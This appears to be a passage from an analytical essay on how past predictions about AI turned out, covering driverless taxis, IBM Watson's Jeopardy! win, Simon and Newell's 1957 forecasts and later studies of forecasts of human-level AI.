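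A prediction of this form can fail only if the event comes too soon, so it is safer than it looks. If driverless taxis never reached 50 cities, the prediction in the third row would still count as right. Brooks partly corrects for this. He predicted that no motorway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, but he marked himself as too optimistic because nobody was working on one. In 2026 he judged that his predictions overall had held up pretty well but had been slightly too optimistic.

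The fourth row matters most for judging surprise because it is the only one where a sceptic may have been badly wrong. Brooks concedes that Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, runs a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count this as a failed prediction, because the cars can call on remote staff when they get stuck. He had already written in his January 2019 review that "driverless" ruled out a human operating the car remotely. But Waymo's staff don't steer. They look at the camera images and tell the car what to do next, which Brooks himself says is different from taking the wheel. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door, so the service may fall short of his description there too. A passenger comparing the service with an ordinary taxi would probably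 still say that Brooks had been several years too pessimistic.

Waymo has a working service, but not a large one. Estimates based on the company's disclosures put its fleet in August 2025 at 1,836 cars: 800 in San Francisco, 500 in Los Angeles, 400 in Phoenix, 100 in Austin and 36 in Atlanta. It planned to double its number of cities during 2026 by opening in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Cruise had been the first company to run a regular service in the centre of a big city. General Motors suspended that service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and closed it a year later.

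Some of the driving still supports what the economists said. When Brooks took three rides with Cruise one evening in 2022, he noticed that the car avoided left turns across oncoming traffic, the manoeuvre Levy and Murnane had chosen as their example in 2004, and tended to make three right turns instead. In November 2025 he had to stand in the road to keep an empty Waymo from squeezing past a truck with a nine-foot load sticking out. The car backed off and tried again twice. He thought any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

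A bigger failure followed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested human confirmation. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. Fifteen years after Google's announcement, the cars still needed a human for emergencies, as Levy and Murnane had said in 2013. But that human now worked in an office and could look after more than one car, so the technology could replace more drivers than if each car needed its own human.

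### How the verdict depends on the definition

When Brooks made his predictions in 2018, most people took "self-driving car" to mean a family car that would take its owner anywhere, but by 2026 they usually meant a taxi in one of a few cities. Engineers call a car level 4 if it never needs a human to take over but may be limited to certain areas and weather, and level 5 if it has no such limits. No company claimed to have reached level 5.

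| What counts as arrival | When it happened | Early or late |
|---|---|---|
| A car drives through city traffic with a safety driver | 2010 | Early by Levy and Murnane's apparent expectations and by Templeton's. On time or slightly early by Thrun's forecast of December 2007. A year late by Kurzweil's |
| A taxi service in part of one big city, with nobody in the driver's seat | 2022 to 2024 | Late by Brin's forecast and Ford's. Early by Thrun's forecasts of 2030 and about 2035, and probably by Brooks's |
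| A car on sale to the public that never needs a driver | Not by January 2026 | Late by General Motors' forecast of 2018 |
| A car that can drive anywhere a human can | Not by January 2026 | Undecided. In 2005 Thrun had no doubt that the technology would exist by about 2055 |

Brynjolfsson and McAfee used the first definition when they wrote that driving had gone from impossible to achieved in six years. But their book was about employment, and a car with a paid driver and a paid observer on board doesn't put anyone out of work, so the second definition suits their purpose better. By that definition, the milestone came about 18 to 20 years after 2004. The decade covered by Levy and Murnane's chapter on "The Next Ten Years" ended in 2014 with no driverless taxi service in any American city.

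## Whether Watson arrived early

IBM already had a question-answering program when it started working on *Jeopardy!*. Four people had worked on the program for six years, and it ranked among the best in government evaluations. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that it answered 13% of 500 clues from old episodes correctly. Watson beat Jennings and Rutter about four years later. Whether that was early depends on how likely such an improvement had seemed, and on how much of the win came from better answers rather than speed on the buzzer.

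### How Watson answered a clue

Watson began by parsing a clue's grammar and looking for words that showed what kind of thing the answer was. In one of IBM's examples, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", the word "he" shows only that the answer is a man. Another clue might ask for a river or a chess move. The team counted 2,500 answer types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common types covered fewer than half of the clues, so writing a program for each type would not have worked. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

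Next, Watson searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, and pulled out several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. If the right answer was not among the candidates, no later step could recover it. A quick filter then cut the list to about 100.

Watson searched again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. One passage it found for Nixon read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. One counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, and another looked for long matching sequences. Ford and Nixon scored about the same on both, since the passage contains both names. A program that compared who had done what to whom scored Nixon higher, because he received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places.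 For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's most likely candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, and combined the scores into a single estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. It had learned from old clues with known answers how to weigh the scores. If its confidence was high enough for the state of the game, it buzzed. All this took two hours per clue on one processor, so IBM spread the work over about 2,500 cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds.

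### From 13% to a win

A *Jeopardy!* player loses money for a wrong answer and so has to judge when to stay silent. IBM therefore measured precision, the share of Watson's answers that were right. A program that can answer only 40% of clues correctly can still reach 80% precision if it answers half of all clues and that half includes every clue it can get right. The team thought a champion would need to answer about 70% of clues with more than 80% precision.

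Watson met that target in 2010. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the full system got 71.1% of 3,508 unseen clues right when it had to answer every one.

| Stage | Right when answering every clue | Precision when answering 70% of clues |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | 13% | Not given |
| Mid-2008 | Over 50% | Not given |
| End of 2008 | Not given | About 70% |
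| 2010 | Not given | About 85% |
| Full system, reported in 2013 | 71.1% | Not given |

Most of the improvement came in about the first year after the team gave up on adapting the old program and adopted a new design in late 2007. Gains then became smaller because the remaining clues were either very hard or of rare kinds. The later gains still mattered a lot in the game, since the share of wrong answers at the 70% level halved from 30% to 15% between the end of 2008 and 2010.

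IBM compared these figures with nearly 2,000 past games. Winners had typically answered 40 to 50% of the clues with 85 to 95% precision, and Jennings had averaged 62% with 92% precision. The comparison favors Watson because it had no rivals in these tests, whereas a human who knows an answer gets no credit for it if someone else buzzes first. Jennings was probably still better at answering clues in 2010.

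### What people had predicted

The clearest dated forecast came from Watson's builders. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, wrote that his group's feasibility study at the end of 2006 concluded that success should be possible in three to five years, or between late 2009 and late 2011. The group reasoned that computers had become fast enough, automated reasoning had improved, and plenty of usable data existed. The match took place on 14 January 2011, a month before it aired, so Watson was on time by this forecast.

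Ferrucci gave the same range in the AI Podcast's *The Story of IBM Watson Winning in Jeopardy*, but both accounts date from after the win. He gave no probability, and like Thrun with the cars, he was forecasting his own work. IBM could add staff if the project fell behind, and it had no reason to put Watson on television before the system was ready.

Other people at IBM were far more doubtful. Executives had been offering the project around the company for several years, and Ferrucci says that most people thought it impossible and nobody else was willing to lead it. Even after management approved it, many of the technical staff had doubts. In June 2010, The New York Times' *What Is I.B.M.'s Watson?* reported that nobody had tried *Jeopardy!* before because experts assumed it was "simply too hard". This report is better evidence than a later memory because it came out months before the match,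 but Watson was already beating former contestants in practice games. The experts' assumption is also hard to score because it gives no date, as with the roboticists' "too hard" about the desert race. A biography of Ferrucci from the University of Manchester says the results "out-performed all expectations", but they can't have outperformed the expectations in his own study.

Question-answering researchers had once set themselves much more ambitious dates. *Issues, Tasks and Program Structures to Roadmap Research in Question & Answering* (Burger, Cardie and colleagues, 2003) listed targets for each year from 2001 to 2005. Despite the 2003 date, the committee presumably drew up the plan around 2000, since its first target was for 2001. Programs were to combine facts from several documents and recognise when the documents held no answer in 2001, explain why an answer was right by 2003, and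 handle expert questions by 2005, such as how likely the Federal Reserve was to raise interest rates at its next meeting.

Watson could not do that in 2011, so by the roadmap the field was at least six years late. In 2005, IBM's earlier program got fewer than half of the questions right in the government evaluations, which mostly asked for simple facts. But the committee described the vision behind the plan as "deliberately ambitious" and saw it partly as a starting point to scale back from. The roadmap's dates show what researchers were aiming for, and probably not what they thought had an even chance of happening.

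By the time of the match, a win was no longer very surprising. In 2010 Watson was winning 64% of its practice games against former contestants. For someone who gave it the same chance of beating Jennings and Rutter, a win would have carried only 0.64 bits of surprise, less than the result of a coin toss. The two champions were stronger than most of those opponents, but Watson was still improving. Any large surprise would have been among people who had judged the task in 2006 or earlier, and the doubters among them gave no dates or probabilities.

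### The buzzer and Toronto

In 2011, commenters on LessWrong argued about whether Watson deserved its win. One found the win disappointing because a machine can press a button faster than a finger can. Someone replied that Jennings was probably at least as quick, since Watson also had to press a physical buzzer and Jennings could start pressing before the signal. According to another comment, the humans waited for a light, which took them tenths of a second to perceive, while Watson received an electronic signal and could buzz within about eight milliseconds. Jennings could try to anticipate the light, but no human can time this precisely enough to beat Watson to the buzzer regularly.

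The buzzer therefore gave Watson a real advantage. It also helped that Watson received the clues as text, and that IBM and the show had agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures, sound or spoken instructions. In PBS's *Smartest Machine*, the Watson team told a viewer that they had considered speech recognition and trained it on the host's voice, but that the main challenge was answering the questions. Scott Aaronson thought Watson would still have done amazingly well if the contestants had simply taken turns, though the match would have been much closer. This seems right, and the final scores greatly exaggerate how much more Watson knew than its opponents. But the buzzer doesn't explain any of the rise from 13% to 71%, because IBM measured that without one.

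Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a hero of the Second World War and its second largest after a battle. Both humans answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. Watson gave category titles little weight because it had learned in training that they were an unreliable guide to the answer. One LessWrong commenter first said that Watson ignored the titles, then looked it up and corrected himself. A reader of The New Atlantis (2011) passed on IBM's claim that Watson got the clue right when the words "this US city" were in the clue itself. The blogger replied that the category clearly restricted the answer in this case, and that a human contestant would surely have agreed.

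The error also came in the one round where every player has to answer, so Watson could not stay silent when unsure. Still, it shows that Watson could not invent a search plan that the clue did not suggest. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a reasonably smart person would think of large cities with two airports, recall the airports' names, and check whether any sounded like a battle. Watson could break a clue into steps when the wording set them out. For example, when asked for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, it could first list the four.

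### A supercharged search engine?

The New Atlantis called Watson "essentially search engine technology" with some basic language processing added. IBM's experiments partly support this. When Brown and colleagues removed all 50 programs that scored evidence, Watson still got 50.0% of clues right, so search and an initial ranking accounted for most of its correct answers. But that was nearly four times the score of IBM's older program, and another existing system, from Carnegie Mellon, had scored below 15%. If search technology was enough, both systems should have done much better.

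No single discovery explains the difference. The 50 scoring programs together added 21.1 percentage points, or about 0.4 each, and removing any one of them reduced that gain by less than a point. A LessWrong commenter took Watson's many parts and shrinking gains as evidence for Robin Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many small tricks. The critics suspected that the tricks were specific to *Jeopardy!*.

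IBM tested this in 2008 by running Watson's design on the questions from the government evaluations. It got about 35% right without changes. The team then spent a few weeks adding parts from older systems and retraining the weights, which raised the score to more than 60%. The older systems had scored below 50%, even though they were built for those questions. The team also avoided fixes that would help only on the show. For example, one clue about the novel *Ivanhoe* was hard for Watson to process because it contained both "his" and "her", but the team found that such clues were very rare and left the problem alone. Watson was therefore a real advance in answering factual questions, though both tests involved short questions whose answers were already in the stored texts.

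Another LessWrong commenter said Watson was comparable to the best narrow AI achievement of any given year, and the flashiest of any three to five years. If so, a field moving at a steady pace would produce something like Watson every few years, so Watson alone is little evidence that progress had sped up.

### Whether anyone could have built it in 2000

Aaronson asked whether something like Watson could have existed in 2000, which depends partly on hardware. A reader replied that Watson ran at 80 trillion operations a second, compared with 4.9 trillion for the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2000. At that ratio, a clue that took Watson three to five seconds would have taken the older machine about 50 to 80 seconds. That would have been too slow for television but fast enough to show that the method worked.

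Developing the method would have been harder. IBM's team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, each using about 2,000 hours of processor time. The total was about 11 million hours, or 1,250 years on a single processor. In 2000, few organisations could have spared that much computing for a quiz show. There was also less text to search. Another reader thought the main thing missing in 2000 was Wikipedia, which began in 2001.

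But faster computers alone would not have produced Watson. The government evaluations gave programs a week to answer 500 questions, about 20 minutes each, and IBM's older program still got only about a third right. Watson needed a new design and a larger team, which grew from about a dozen people to 25. If IBM had started a few years earlier, it could perhaps have won a few years earlier, but probably not by 2000. If an earlier win was possible, part of the surprise in 2011 was that a company was willing to pay for the project, as it had been with Google's cars.

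Aaronson thought it would be great news for AI if Watson had been impossible ten years earlier. That would suggest that the obstacle to understanding language had been too little computing power and memory rather than too little insight into how the brain works. Asked whether Watson had changed his pessimism about human-like AI, he joked that he now expected the singularity in 4,000 years instead of 5,000, and admitted that he had made up both numbers.

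### Who was surprised

John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, was not surprised that Watson won. He assumed that a big company would stage such an event only if it firmly expected to win, and he already knew that computers could answer trivia questions moderately well. About ten years earlier, a contestant on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* had phoned a friend of Langford's for help. The friend typed the question and the possible answers into a program Langford had written, which used Google to find the answer that appeared with the question on the most web pages. It worked, although choosing from a short list is much easier than finding an answer without one.

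Langford thought the people surprised by Watson were those who believe humans are exceptional. They had regarded arithmetic and chess as the essence of intelligence until machines did them better, and now the same thing had happened with *Jeopardy!*. He wrote that people who worked on such systems probably saw Watson as a good assembly of existing technology with several twists.

This explains the public's reaction better than the experts'. The doubters at IBM in 2006 were computer scientists who, as Ferrucci put it, "understood the magnitude of the problems". They presumably did not think trivia was uniquely human. They knew how badly existing programs performed, but may have underestimated how much a large team could gain by combining them.

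### What came after

IBM turned to medicine almost at once. According to Society for Science's *Watson a game-changer for science*, a professor at Columbia University soon had medical students training Watson to answer doctors' questions. By 2013 Ferrucci was working on a machine that would suggest diagnoses, show its evidence and ask the doctor for more information. IBM (2012) wrote in a guide for businesses that systems like Watson could "transform how organizations think, act, and operate".

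The results fell far short of this. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors and then shelved it. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to an investment firm.

The quiz win was weak evidence that Watson would succeed in medicine. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, which somebody has usually written down, and IBM could train and test Watson on many thousands of old clues with known answers. A patient's best treatment may not appear in any text, specialists may disagree about it, and a doctor who needs advice gains little from a machine that gives no answer when its confidence is low. Langford, who was more careful than IBM's marketing, thought uses in limited fields "may become viable" within a few years, particularly if the machine could indicate when it didn't have a reliable answer.

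In February 2011 Goertzel was "wholly confident" that within ten years Watson's descendants would play *Jeopardy!* without any stupid mistakes. By early 2021 the best language models could answer many *Jeopardy!* questions but still made silly errors, so his prediction was somewhat too early. These models also weren't descended from Watson. Each was a single large neural network trained on text, without any of Watson's special parts.

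Marvin Minsky saw promise in Watson's mix of techniques, but the systems that overtook it rely far more on a single method. This is another reason not to treat Watson's many small gains as a sign of how AI would progress. Aaronson asked what next step after *Jeopardy!* IBM could use for a publicity stunt in 2025. He ruled out open conversation with a machine that passes for human as too big a step. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were having open-ended conversations with language models. Someone who judged the pace of AI from Watson alone would probably have expected much less progress.

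## How early expert predictions of AI turned out

The doubters at IBM were too pessimistic about Watson. AI researchers are better known for being too optimistic, and an old joke says human-level AI is always twenty years away, but their record is more mixed than that. If they really had been too optimistic for half a century, milestones that came sooner than they expected would have been a striking change. The record also differs between single milestones and human-level AI. We can measure how far off the forecasts were for the many milestones that have been reached, but since human-level AI hasn't arrived, any forecast of it has either already proved too early or is still open.

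### Simon's speech and other dated milestones

The most famous failed predictions come from a talk that Herbert Simon prepared with his colleague Allen Newell and gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), makes four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

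Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech at the time, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the chess program behind the prediction and said, "I laughed, because I knew too much about chess". The person was recalling this long afterwards and dated the speech to 1956.

Simon had predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His deadline for the theorem is harder to score because he didn't define "important". In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that proof counts as important, it came 29 years after his deadline, and under a stricter definition his error was larger.

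A few other early forecasts had clear enough dates to score. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool 30% of its questioners in a short typed conversation. A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy did so at a contest in 2014, but won little acclaim from researchers, and language models did it comfortably by 2024. In 1968 John McCarthy, founder of Stanford's AI project, and Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, bet the chess master David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet, but lost to a program in 1989. In a book published in 1990, Kurzweil extrapolated from the steady rise in chess programs' ratings. He later said this gave a date of 1998 for a computer to beat the world champion.

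| Forecaster | Milestone | Date predicted | Date reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computer fools 30% of questioners | 2000 | 2014 to 2024 | 14 to 24 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer beats the world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest | At least 29 years too early |
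| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics accept a computer's music | 1967 | No clear date | Cannot be scored |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Not by 2026 | At least 59 years too early |
| Shannon, 1963 | Spectacular results from simulated nerve cells | Not before 1973 to 1983 | Mid-1980s at the earliest | Right |
| McCarthy and Michie, 1968 | Program beats Levy at chess | 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
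| Kurzweil, 1990 | Computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | 1997 | 1 year too late |

Five of these eight predictions gave dates that were too early, but three of the five come from Simon's speech. The list also isn't a fair sample, since Simon's chess prediction is famous for being wrong. In the largest errors about Go, experts expected computers to take much longer than they did, while company executives predicted driverless cars far too early. The table therefore supports the view that some pioneers were badly overconfident, but it doesn't establish a general rule about experts.

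Kurzweil's forecast was much better than Simon's, partly because it was easier: he made it seven years before the event, when programs were already beating strong players. But he also had a measured trend to extend, and trends seem to help in general. In *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*, Mullins graded 423 technology forecasts and found that those based on trend analysis were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Long-term forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, so technology forecasters in general don't seem to share the bias that AI researchers are accused of in the joke. But the analysis left out 12 outliers, and an error as large as Simon's might have counted as one.

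The chess prediction still affected AI's reputation in 2011. The day before Watson's first match aired, the AI researcher Peter Norvig wrote a newspaper article explaining why AI had not failed, although it might seem so to the layman. He compared it with cancer research, which had brought no single cure but steady improvement on many related problems (Norvig, 2011, in *The Machine Age*). Readers who thought AI had failed presumably didn't expect much from Watson.

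### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Some research supports the joke about twenty years in the case of human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many gave no date, and some were arguments that AI was impossible. The other 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

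Few of the 95 predictions included both a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each to a single date. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the median expert's date if a source reported a group of experts. If a forecast was for something slightly below or above human level, he used its date without adjustment. He also had to interpret phrases like "during this century", which could mean either a deadline or a range with a midpoint.

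Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years or more. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Of the 33 they counted as non-expert, 13 (39%) did the same. They also plotted 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI arriving, and these followed much the same pattern as the other two groups. They concluded that expertise did not detectably improve predictions, and that recent forecasters might well be repeating old mistakes.

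The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because only forecasts with fairly short deadlines could have failed by then. But Armstrong and Sotala did test and reject another popular explanation, the Maes–Garreau law, which says that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

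They had expected the experts to do poorly, because predicting AI lacks most of the features that earlier research had found in tasks where experts tend to have good judgment. Weather forecasters, for instance, make similar predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right, but somebody who predicts human-level AI in 30 years has to wait that long to find out, and nobody has built such a machine before. The problem is also hard to break into parts that people can judge separately, although some forecasters tried. The only clear point in the AI forecasters' favour was that everyone expects some error in such predictions.

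Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from a lot of ordinary work, and people can predict it fairly well, just as they can predict when a video game will be released. Insight needs an idea that nobody has had yet, such as one that would settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from the nineteenth century. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve such a problem, though Armstrong and Sotala thought the age of this one hinted that a solution wasn't imminent. Many forecasters had argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. They treated the whole problem as grind without showing that it needed no new ideas.

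This explains why a good record in AI research might not make someone a good forecaster of AI. It doesn't show which way the forecasts will be wrong, since a researcher who gets no feedback could settle on a date that is too late as easily as one that is too early.

### A misread column

The finding that experts resembled non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. One column recorded how each prediction was reached, using eight possible labels, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" was on 62 predictions, matching the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably misread this column.

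The label seems to cover experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who gave an argument counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups, because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes did not. The two groups made similar predictions, which is unsurprising given how they were sorted.

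*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the mistaken finding. MIRI did not add a warning to the original paper until October 2017, according to its *Revisions*.

Grace's group, AI Impacts, had meanwhile cleaned the data, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. The group removed duplicates, results of large surveys, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few that the original search had missed. This reduced the 95 predictions to 65, but the median date by Armstrong's method remained 2030.

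AI Impacts also separated forecasters who were researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-like abilities, from other AI researchers. Armstrong then recalculated the cluster for the new groups. The last column below covers only predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
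| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now differ, with most AGI researchers fitting the joke while other AI researchers typically put human-level AI about forty years away or more. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others". The samples are small, with 16 ordinary AI researchers and six futurists in the last column, and they don't show which group is more accurate. People who choose to work on AGI may be enthusiasts who underestimate the difficulty, or they may understand the prospects better than colleagues who work on narrower problems.

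People who make public predictions probably don't represent their colleagues very well, since predicting that nothing will happen soon attracts little attention. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups, about half the surveys gave later dates and the rest gave roughly the same ones. It estimated the difference at about a decade.

### How optimistic the pioneers were

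Six of the predictions in the cleaned collection are much older than the rest, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole collection. If each prediction were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it only 1.6% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But the sample is small, and most of the six came from people who had chosen to publish optimistic views. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts to determine the extent of the optimism.

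Some early predictions of AI were as extreme as their reputation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine more intelligent than any human would come in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years, which made the expected wait about 24 years. Marvin Minsky, then 33, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before that had happened, though he had said only that it might.

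Muehlhauser found other quotations less striking in context. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he predicted that people would keep their comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unstructured problems and dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubted that Simon was talking about human-level AI.

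This defense only partly works. Comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him if her time is worth more in court. Simon could likewise have believed, without contradiction, that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still do some. The context shows that he didn't expect machines to take all the work by 1980, but his prediction about their abilities was still wrong by at least 46 years.

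Another well-known quotation may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also contained factual errors. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months. Minsky later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take four to 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981.

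The optimists did not convince everyone. At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who did not claim to be an expert in computers, asked "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research got its name, thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". He expected some methods to produce important progress within ten or twenty years, but correctly predicted that simulated networks of nerve cells would not.

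The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a fierce attack on AI research in 1965. Muehlhauser found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues also judged Dreyfus very prescient, but thought that anyone applying sensible tests of reliability at the time would have trusted the founders of the field instead. Muehlhauser suspected that he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of reading, but probably not after more than 40. He wrote this knowing how the next fifty years had gone, so he may have overestimated his own scepticism.

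Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts talked about expecting human-level AI in the next few decades. Government funding had fallen, and researchers remembered how badly the early predictions had failed. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s mainly concerned expert systems for narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The phrase "AI winter" comes from researchers who worried in 1984 that expectations had become too high.

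The search for predictions found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three extrapolated trends in computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. Because experts mostly weren't giving dates, there is hardly any evidence from those two decades for the joke that experts have always said "twenty years".

The collection also contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 predictions to three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The futurists read one another's arguments, so the similar dates many of them gave are weaker evidence of a general human habit than 18 independent guesses would have been. Searching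 other circles might have produced quite different results. By 2018 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

### The 1972 poll

One early source is a poll, so it doesn't depend on which experts volunteered predictions. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the results of this 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Michie offered the results only as samples of opinion, because he thought nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

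| Time from 1972 | Share of answers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | Too early |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | Too early |
| More than 50 years | 42% | Still open |

These percentages are Muehlhauser's. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the results slightly differently, with almost everybody expecting to wait more than twenty years. The two accounts are probably compatible if most of the 27% chose exactly twenty years, which was one of the answer options.

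Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that the median answer in 1972 was 50 years, whereas most surveys since then had given 30 to 40. The experts of 1972 therefore expected a longer wait than those in most later surveys. Grace thought the coarse answer options might have led some people who would have said 35 years to choose 50. If the estimates within the 20-to-50-year band were spread evenly, the median would have been about 42 years, or 2014.

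Nearly 60% of the respondents' predictions have now proved too early, but the group did much better than Simon or Good. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the group's median forecast, made 58 years earlier, will have been off by 8 to 16 years. That would be a respectable result for such a hard question. The poll didn't ask for probabilities, so we can't tell from it how confident the respondents were.

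The poll had almost no influence on the 2012 study because Armstrong's method reduced a group of experts to a single median, which counted the same as one person's guess. Grace noticed that the poll also appeared twice in the original data, under different authors. She counted 63 answers in the poll, against only 11 other predictions in the collection from before 1980. An estimate of what early experts believed should therefore give the poll most of the weight, and the poll doesn't support the idea that they all expected human-level AI within twenty years.

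No comparable survey seems to have followed for more than thirty years. Respondents to some of the later surveys were much less optimistic than the futurists had been. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reports that at a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, 82% of those polled expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years or never to arrive. Many of them may not have been AI researchers. But if experts held similar views, they had become cautious by the time IBM began work on Watson, and fast progress could easily have surprised them.

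### Whether anyone has scored the same people on both

When Armstrong first posted his results in 2012, a reader thought it would be more useful to check forecasters' track records than to compare groups. The reader reasoned that some people who had predicted human-level AI must also have predicted milestones that had since arrived, such as victories at chess or *Jeopardy!* or driving in traffic. The reader asked whether those who had been right about the milestones gave different dates for human-level AI, and what the overall forecast would be if their opinions counted for more.

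Nobody appears to have published that analysis. Armstrong's volunteers later graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, but he is only one forecaster. In *futurist predictions*, Luu scored several well-known futurists and found that the fairly accurate ones had deep knowledge of the fields they wrote about. This gives some reason to listen to specialists, but Luu didn't design the exercise to weight forecasts of human-level AI.

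The cases above allow only a small comparison between predictions about chess and predictions about broader AI. Simon was 30 years too early about chess and at least 46 years too early about machines that could do any human work. McCarthy was 11 years too early about a computer beating Levy at chess. By Moravec's account, McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years, but by 1977 he was saying it would take anywhere from five to 500 years. Kurzweil was a year too late about a computer beating the world chess champion, and his 2029 date for human-like conversation now looks cautious. These cases suggest that people who were more accurate about chess were also more accurate about broader AI, but three people are too few to establish that. Kurzweil's success with chess also came from extrapolating computers' chess ratings, and human-level AI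 has no comparable rating to extrapolate.

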